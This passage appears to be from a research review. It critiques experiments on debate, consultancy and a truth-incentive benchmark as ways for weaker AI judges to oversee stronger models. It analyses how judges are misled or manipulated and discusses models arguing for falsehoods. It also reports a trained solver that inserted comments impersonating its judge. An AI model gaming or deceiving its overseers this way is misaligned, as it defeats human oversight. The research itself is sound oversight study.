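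Elasky and colleagues replied with figures for the larger Qwen pair on code. The judge approved 86.4% of answers in consultancy and 79.0% in debate. A judge approving answers at random at those rates would score 0.487 and 0.498, so the effect Michael described explains about one of the 14 points. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected, which is 50% for any judge who guesses. The table gives debate's gain over open consultancy on all three measures.

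| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 |

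The upper three gains are significant on every measure, not only macro-F1, though they look smaller when measured by accuracy. Debate could still have helped a little in the lower two pairs, because the experiment could not reliably detect gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. The Opus judge approved about 70% of wrong answers in consultancy and 47% in debate, and the larger Qwen judge's approval rate for wrong answers fell from 61% to 33%. Rejections of correct answers did not increase.

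### Trusting the proposer, or trusting the critic

Elasky and colleagues don't report deference (accepting every answer) as a separate baseline, but their error counts allow the comparison. An overseer could also skip the judge and adopt the critic's opinion.

| Judge | Accept every answer | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Adopt the critic's opinion | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 78.3% | 80.5% | 89.4% | 87.9% |
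| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 75.8% | 80.8% | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 63.0% | 69.7% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

Debate beats accepting every answer by 12 to 29 points. It had no such clear lead over deference in the Google DeepMind comparison, where the expert was usually right more often.

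Adopting the critic's opinion is a much harder baseline to beat. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's accuracy was within three points of the critic's. The critic is the same model as the proposer, so most of what debate added was the strong model's check of its own work. That check is useful if the critic is honest, but then an overseer barely needs the judge. These results are little evidence of how well the judge would do if the critic might be dishonest, because no critic was trying to mislead it.

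Michael made a similar criticism, commenting that the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". He accepted that open consultancy is more realistic in some ways, but thought oversight research should test the adversarial case. The researchers agreed that their debate was not adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both kinds.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic offers a "usable advantage". For this, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

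One of the programming problems was to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. For three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program also accepted requests for 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge ran the sample inputs from the problem statement, found no error and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the lower limit was wrong. The judge then tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected it.

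The gpt-oss judge approved a faulty program with 99% confidence, despite an equally good hint from the critic that the program failed when the input was 0. The judge's reply cited a special case for 0 that the program did not contain.

In the two pairs where debate made no difference, the critic was either no better than the judge at classifying answers or better by less than a point. Those judges also checked answers less when a critic was present. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer for itself 82% of the time in consultancy and 31% in debate. The three judges that debate helped had checked for themselves at least 88% of the time in both settings.

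Five pairs can't establish the rule, and the researchers call it a hypothesis. A property with no bearing on debate would still rank the three successful pairs above the other two one time in ten. The researchers also looked at other properties that failed to separate the pairs, which makes a chance match more likely. Both requirements failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether failing only one would stop debate from working. The three successful pairs were also the most capable.

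The link between the critic's advantage and debate's gain over the answer alone is also partly automatic. A judge who always copied the critic would score the same as the critic, so debate's gain would equal the critic's advantage.

The evidence that judges check the critic's claims is weaker. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts, and no person had verified its labels. Elasky and colleagues were more sceptical in their June update, writing that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping". The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because the questions a good critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too.

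### When the consultant's defence lowers the baseline

The June update also added three pairs on mathematics problems. Elasky and colleagues count two of them as successes for debate, but the table shows how much this depends on the baseline. Scores are macro-F1 multiplied by 100, and the last two columns are differences between scores.

| Proposer and judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy | Gain over answer alone |
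|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 | +15.5 | +4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 | +6.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 | +3.4 | −5.0 |

Open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer, made every judge 7 to 11 points worse than when it saw only the answer. The researchers read transcripts and found that the defence led judges to approve more wrong answers. Consultancy was therefore an easier baseline to beat than the answer alone, even though it gave the judge more to read. The gpt-oss pair counts as a success only because consultancy made the judge worse, and showing the judge only the answer would have worked as well as debate.

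The choice of baseline matters much less on code and logic. The three successful pairs gained 15 to 19 points over the answer alone, which is about the same as their gain over consultancy or slightly more.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

The code judge's original instructions were long and mostly sceptical. It had to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, reject an answer only if it could name an input that made the program fail, and lean towards approval when in doubt. In transcripts from the larger Qwen pair, the researchers found cases where the proposer and critic were both right and the judge overruled them by inventing a bug. In one case, the judge claimed that a program corrupted a list when an index was −1, although the line above prevented this.

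They suspected that the instructions encouraged such inventions, so they removed all four and had the judge decide again on the same transcripts. They also repeated both versions with a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the proposer and critic. The scores are again macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Instructions | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Debate | Debate's gain over consultancy |
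|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 | +1.9 |

Debate's score stayed between 83.3 and 84.7, while consultancy's rose by 8.2 points with the simpler instructions and by 11.3 with the stronger judge, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank. With both changes, the remaining advantage of 1.9 points was not statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate of the advantage for the original judge, and say that a low consultancy score had inflated the larger estimate.

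They suggest that the old instructions made the judge overrule correct proposers when there was no critic, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the original consultancies, the judge wrongly rejected an answer on only 3.5% of the questions. Correcting all of those errors and nothing else would have raised macro-F1 to about 73, well short of the 77.4 reached under the simpler instructions. The judge must also have caught more wrong answers, which makes sense because two of the deleted instructions favoured approval.

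Simpler instructions lowered every score for gpt-oss-20B, with debate's falling from 78.7 to 73.2, partly because that judge then often failed to give its verdict in the required format. A fair comparison would optimize the instructions for each protocol separately, since wording that suits debate may lower consultancy's score. The researchers did not repeat the logic experiments with simpler instructions, so it is unclear whether the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there would also shrink.

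### What the two-consultant figures subtract

A debate uses two speakers, so its gain might come from the extra computation. To test this, Elasky and colleagues had two consultants write and defend their own answers to the code problems without seeing each other's work. They write in the main text that this "does not close the gap to debate" and report differences of +2.1 points (p = 0.24) for the larger Qwen pair and −5.6 points (p = 0.003) for the smaller one.

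An appendix shows that the researchers calculated these figures by subtracting the score with one consultant from the score with two. The figures are easy to mistake for debate's lead over two consultants. Under that reading, the larger pair's result would mean that a second consultant had nearly closed the gap with debate.

| Pair | One consultant | Two consultants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
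| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 69.5 | 71.7 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 69.4 | 63.8 | −5.6 |

For the larger pair, the figures support the researchers' reading. Debate scored 83.3 under the original instructions, still about 11.6 points ahead of two consultants. But the simpler instructions raised the score with one consultant to 77.4, nearly four times the gain from adding a second consultant. Nobody has tested two consultants with the simpler instructions.

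For the smaller pair, debate did not outperform a single consultant in the main experiment, so there was no gap for a second consultant to close. The 5.6-point drop shows only that adding a second consultant can make results worse.

This arrangement also differs from double consultancy elsewhere because the consultants did not have to defend opposing answers and the judge gave a separate verdict on each. The test therefore controls for computation but doesn't isolate the value of rebuttal.

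The researchers' token counts are better evidence against the computation argument. For the larger Qwen pair, a version of debate that showed the judge the answer and the critic's opening used about 31,000 tokens per problem, against 38,000 for consultancy, and scored 84.6. This version also beat consultancy on both logic pairs while using fewer tokens.

### A negative result three months earlier

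In a February 2026 post, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly the opposite. They too let participants choose their own positions, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in 4 and did better in 1. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well when it saw only the proposed answers.

The worst result came from debates in which two proposers each wrote a program and argued for it. The GPT-5 judge approved 90% of the wrong programs after these debates, compared with 39% after two separate consultancies and 30% when it saw only the programs. When both programs were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right.

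The May paper instead attributes the inflated approval rate to faulty tests and ambiguous specifications in the programming dataset. In one problem, the description implied that a list of dates from 1 to 10 January should have ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote sensible programs and the judge approved them, but the test counted the approvals as mistakes. The same tests also graded the consultancies, so errors like this, though real, don't readily explain why the rate was 90% in one protocol and 39% in the other. The later study also changed the models, datasets and roles, and any of these changes could have produced the improvement.

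Debate's only win in February came partly from a drop in the consultancy baseline. On logic puzzles with one GPT-5 proposer, debate trailed consultancy 72.6% to 78.0%. When the researchers generated four versions of each speech and kept the highest-scoring one, debate led 80.1% to 75.0%. Debate's score rose by 7.5 points and consultancy's fell by 3.0, for a total swing of 10.5 points.

### Debate as the baseline

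Jiang and colleagues used debate, usually the protocol being tested, as the baseline. In their own protocol, disagreement resolution, two consultants start with different answers and try to work out together which is right. In each of up to five turns, each consultant reads the other's reasoning, lists the points where they disagree, says who has the stronger case on each, and keeps its answer or switches to the other. The discussion ends when they agree, and the judge can accept or overrule the result. In the debate baseline, both consultants must defend their initial answers for all five turns.

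The tests used the 620 expert-level questions described earlier. The overall averages hide a large difference between the two pairs of consultants.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Deference to the better consultant | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |
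| *Resolution's gain over debate* | +4.3 | +21.3 | +12.9 |
| *Resolution's gain over double consultancy* | −2.8 | +13.0 | +5.1 |
| *Resolution's gain over deference* | −7.9 | +2.7 | −2.5 |

The 12.9-point gain over debate is the largest of the three average gains because debate was the weakest baseline. Only Jiang and colleagues' own protocol generally beat double consultancy, although they write that both interactive protocols did. Debate scored lower than double consultancy in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge, dataset and consultants.

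The judge did very little in disagreement resolution. The consultants reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted the result in 605 of 607 recorded cases. The protocol's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how often the consultants agree on the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants follow their instructions and reason reliably, so the results don't show what would happen if two dishonest models agreed on a false answer.

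They also rebalanced the questions so that each consultant was right about half the time. Resolution then averaged 58.8% over the 12 combinations, and debate averaged 42.4%. Trusting either consultant would have scored about 50%, so resolution beat deference by roughly 9 points, after losing by 2.5 before the rebalancing. This shows that the discussion added something beyond following the stronger model. A developer who knew which model was stronger would still care more about the original comparison.

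The paper also argues mathematically that cooperation beats debate when the judge is weak. The argument guarantees that the consultants agree on the truth with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the average squared difference between a consultant's confidence and the outcome. But the experiment recorded confidence only as 25%, 50% or 75%. Even a perfect consultant would have a β of 0.25² = 0.0625, so the guaranteed probability could never exceed 50%, the same as chance.

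Jiang and colleagues omitted several baselines. They did not test a single consultant with a judge, or a debate in which a debater may concede. They also ran debate without selecting the most persuasive arguments, although they followed the method of Khan and colleagues, who had found that selection makes debate more accurate. They did try selection in disagreement resolution, where it made little difference.

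### Does forced advocacy weaken debate too?

The judge in this debate never heard only the case for a wrong answer, as a judge in assigned consultancy can. Each debater argued for its own answer, so none had to start by defending one it rejected, but the rules did not allow debaters to switch answers later.

That restriction would hurt most if debaters tended to give up wrong answers and keep right ones. The rates below are calculated from Jiang and colleagues' figures on how often each consultant switched answers in disagreement resolution.

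| Consultant | Switched when its answer was wrong | Switched when its answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so a judge could have learned nothing from its concessions, but more from Kimi's. Consistent with this, the freedom to switch answers went with a large gain for the pair that included Kimi and a small one for the pair that included GPT-4o.

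Fixed positions seem to be only part of the problem, since double consultancy scored 7.8 points higher than debate even though its consultants also kept defending their original answers. Resolution's 12.9-point gain over debate can be split into 7.8 points for dropping the adversarial exchange and 5.1 for replacing it with a cooperative one. This split is rough because the judges had different instructions in each protocol. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, changing only the instructions moved the consultancy score by about as much as the 7.8-point part.

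Forcing a model to defend a wrong answer can help the judge if the model does it badly. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (Rein, 2024) describes a project that stopped chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy programming questions. Jiang and colleagues print an example of the same weakness, from a puzzle that asked for 24 to be made from 3, 3, 7 and 7. GPT-4o had to keep defending a step that did not lead to a solution. By the fourth round, it called its opponent's solution valid but objected to the use of fractions, and the judge chose the opponent.

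On harder questions, a debater that believes its wrong answer may argue for it well, and the judge may be unable to follow the reply. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate scored 35% and 33% on the hardest set of questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. To find out how much the ban on conceding contributes to these low scores, researchers would need to run the same debates with and without the ban and give the judge the same instructions in both.

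## Scoring the advantage of truth instead of the gain over a baseline

Most experiments on debate score the judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose scoring the expert instead, by how much more reward it gets when arguing for the true answer than for the false one. On school mathematics questions, debate gave truth a much larger advantage than consultancy did. The measure removes the need to pick a reference protocol. But with the simplest scoring rule, it ranks protocols in the same order as accuracy does, and in the experiment the score for a judge with no help was about nine tenths of the score for debate.

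### The agent score difference

The agent, their word for the expert, argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another. Let T be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the first run, and F the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the second. Then

agent score difference = log T − log F

If a judge believes a truthful agent with probability T = 0.8 and a lying one with probability F = 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of T and F is about 0.29. T and F come from different conversations, so they need not add up to 1. They do add up to 1 in a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the agent.

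The benchmark scores the advantage of truth because a model trained with the judge's approval as its reward has an incentive to be truthful only if the truth earns more approval. A positive difference means that T is greater than F, which is Roger's condition for a scheming consultant to choose the true answer. But his T and F referred to the best argument for each side, while the benchmark uses whatever argument the agent produces.

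Judge accuracy can be high even when a protocol gives the agent no incentive to argue for the correct answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, which amounts to deference: the agent chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose, it argued for the correct answer on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics questions, so OpenTrust would score very well on accuracy. But its agent score difference is zero, because the agent gets the maximum score whichever answer it argues for.

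The measure also requires no assumption about how often an adviser tells the truth, because a researcher can find T and F by instructing a model to argue each side in turn. Accuracy in open consultancy does depend on how often current models tell the truth, and more capable models may behave differently.

### The relation to accuracy

The following arithmetic is not from the paper. Suppose the agent scores 1 if the judge picks its answer and 0 otherwise. With h and d as before, arguing for the truth earns h on average. Arguing for the falsehood earns 1 − d, because the agent wins whenever the judge is wrong. So

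agent score difference = h − (1 − d) = h + d − 1

If the researcher assigns each side equally often, the judge's accuracy is A = (h + d)/2, which gives

agent score difference = 2A − 1

The difference rises whenever accuracy rises, so it always ranks protocols in the same order as accuracy does. With the human experts in the New York University study, 84% accuracy in debate becomes 0.68 and 74% in consultancy becomes 0.48. Debate's lead grows from 0.10 to 0.20 only because the scale is twice as long.

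With this simple score and equal assignment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' measure is equivalent to judge accuracy for both simultaneous debate and consultancy, and every ranking in the earlier experiments they criticize is unchanged. Their claim that the equivalence fails for consultancy, and that the comparisons in those experiments are therefore incorrect, is too strong.

The objection is stronger against open consultancy, where accuracy depends on how often the adviser is right but h + d − 1 does not. But the measure avoids that dependence by giving the true and false sides equal weight, just as assigned consultancy does. It is also just as sensitive to how well the experts lie. The 80% accuracy with GPT-4 as consultant becomes 0.60, which is higher than the human consultants' 0.48 because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

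### How a logarithm can change the ranking

The equivalence does not hold when the score depends on the judge's confidence. In this invented example, the judge gives the same probabilities on every question.

| Protocol | T | F | Judge's accuracy | Difference, scored 1 or 0 | Difference, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, very distrustful judge | 0.10 | 0.02 | 50% | 0 | 1.61 |
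| Debate | 0.80 | 0.20 | 100% | 1 | 1.39 |

The distrustful judge rejects every claim, so the judge is right only when the consultant is lying, while debate produces the right answer every time. Consultancy still gets the better logarithmic score, because that score depends only on the ratio of T to F, which is five to one in consultancy and four to one in debate.

Which ranking matters depends on how the developer uses the judge's probabilities. An agent trained on their logarithm would gain slightly more from honesty in consultancy than in debate. An agent trained on the probabilities themselves would gain only 0.08 from honesty in consultancy, against 0.60 in debate. A benchmark score therefore predicts incentives only if it uses the same scoring rule as training.

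The rule can reverse a trend. In the earlier example of consultants who become more persuasive, the judge's acceptance of true answers rises from 90% to 99% and of false ones from 50% to 70%. If these are the values of T and F, truth's advantage grows from 2.2 to 3.7 in log odds, the scale Roger preferred, but shrinks from 0.59 to 0.35 on the benchmark's logarithmic scale.

### Debate, consultancy and propaganda

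Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong solution to each question. The judge was GPT-4o-mini without a calculator. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Some agents therefore had better tools than the judge as well as more ability.

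In the protocol called propaganda, the judge read one argument for one answer and gave a probability. This is a simplified model of training on human ratings. Consultancy also let the judge question the agent, over two or four turns. Debates lasted two or four turns too, with simultaneous or alternating speeches. The unassisted judge gave a probability without hearing from anyone, and the agent's score was the judge's agreement with its answer.

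A logarithmic score becomes infinite when the judge gives an answer no chance at all, so the experiment used negative Brier scores, which are based on squared errors:

agent score difference = −|(T, F) − (1, 0)|² + |(T, F) − (0, 1)|²

This equals 2(T − F), which can range from −2 to 2. When the two sides are assigned equally often, the judge's average confidence in the correct answer is C = (T + 1 − F)/2, so 2(T − F) = 4C − 2. The last column of the table uses this formula to convert the published scores.

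| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average confidence in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Unassisted judge | 1.24 | 81% |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

The conversion is exact for debate between identical debaters and for the unassisted judge. For propaganda and consultancy, it is approximate if the software took each squared term from a single run.

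Debate scored highest, but it beat the unassisted judge by only 3 to 5 points of average confidence. With 100 questions, a score near 81% can have a standard error of almost 4 points, although using the same questions for both protocols makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The researchers call the experiment small and demonstrative.

Consultancy's low score is harder to explain. Propaganda is also one-sided, yet it did as well as no help. The researchers conclude that talking to the agent makes the judge easier to manipulate, but they also gave the two kinds of agent different prompts. Propaganda agents received the debaters' prompt, which mentions an opponent, while consultants were told that their sole goal was to convince the judge. Other experiments give little sign that letting the judge ask questions does such harm. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge became more accurate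 in consultancy with more rounds, and Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary runs that let the judge ask questions.

*Inference-only debate experiments using math problems* (2024), an earlier experiment from the same project, measured judge accuracy on the same kind of questions. With four judges and seven debaters, debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the unassisted judge. Debate later did beat the unassisted judge, but this more likely came from the different models, the calculators or chance than from the new measure, which only rescales the judge's average confidence for debate and the unassisted judge.

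### More capable agents

The researchers also report that more capable debaters gave truth a larger advantage, as Khan and colleagues had found. They measure capability by the expected agent score, which averages the agent's scores for the two sides according to how often it would argue for each. If D is the agent score difference, the agent argues for the truth with probability

q = e^(D/β) / (1 + e^(D/β))

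β describes how loosely the agent follows its incentives. When β is close to 0, the agent always chooses the side with the higher reward, and when β is very large, it chooses at random. The experiment used β = 1.

Some of the trend follows from these definitions. When two copies of a model debate, the judge's probability for the correct answer determines both quantities. Raising that probability from 0.8 to 0.9 on a question increases the difference from 1.2 to 1.6 and the expected agent score from −0.36 to −0.29. Anything that made the judge more confident in correct answers could therefore produce an upward slope, even if the debaters had not become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues' tournament is better evidence because they rated the debaters first and then tested the judge's accuracy on new questions.

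### Would the judge have done as well alone?

A judge who already knows the answers gives truth a large advantage under almost any protocol. To find out whether the protocol helped, a researcher still has to subtract the unassisted judge's score, which is itself a baseline.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* argues that this is why researchers must measure the judge's beliefs before the debate. In one of its settings, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 85.3% before debate to 78.9% after it, a drop that was not quite significant (p = 0.068). With the simple score of 1 or 0, debate in this setting has an agent score difference of 0.58, which looks like a strong incentive to be honest, but the judge's answers before the debate would have given 0.71.

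### Would the agent choose to lie?

The score difference measures an incentive, but not how strongly a model responds to it. If we assume β = 1, a difference of 1.4 implies that the agent argues for the truth 80% of the time, and a difference of 0.35 implies 59%. The experiment did not test what the agents would choose.

An average can also hide questions on which lying is rewarded. If the judge is always certain, a Brier difference of 1.4 means that the false answer wins on 15% of questions. A model that recognised those questions would score higher by lying on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst differences as well as the average, because a single rare failure could be catastrophic.

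Models seem to respond to what they expect a judge to favor, but their expectations can be wrong. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let four models choose sides on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. The models often argued against their own views when told that the judge's views conflicted with theirs, but rarely did so without a description of the judge. The real judge had instructions to be objective, and all four models debated more persuasively for the side they believed, so a model that switched could be giving up the side more likely to win. The questions had no correct answers and the models were not trained on the judge's verdicts, so the result is only loose evidence about lying for reward.

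The benchmark also relies on models that are prompted to argue for a falsehood. Its creators acknowledge that the results assume current models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well. Training can produce tactics that such a test would miss. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, for example, a solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge.

### Later use

Nobody appears to have published a reply to the benchmark, and later researchers have made little use of it. Recchia and colleagues mention its criticism of assigned consultancy in one sentence, but use open consultancy and deference for their own comparisons. Elasky and colleagues do not cite the benchmark, and their main measure is the macro-F1 of the judge's verdicts.

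Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) tests the effect of the incentive directly. A model wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and a weaker model scored them as the judge. The study then checked whether favouring the highest-scoring solutions made the chosen one more likely to be correct. On programming problems, selecting by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. On logic puzzles, selecting by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. The main test covered only 28 questions in three subjects, and selecting among finished answers may not reproduce everything a model would learn in training.
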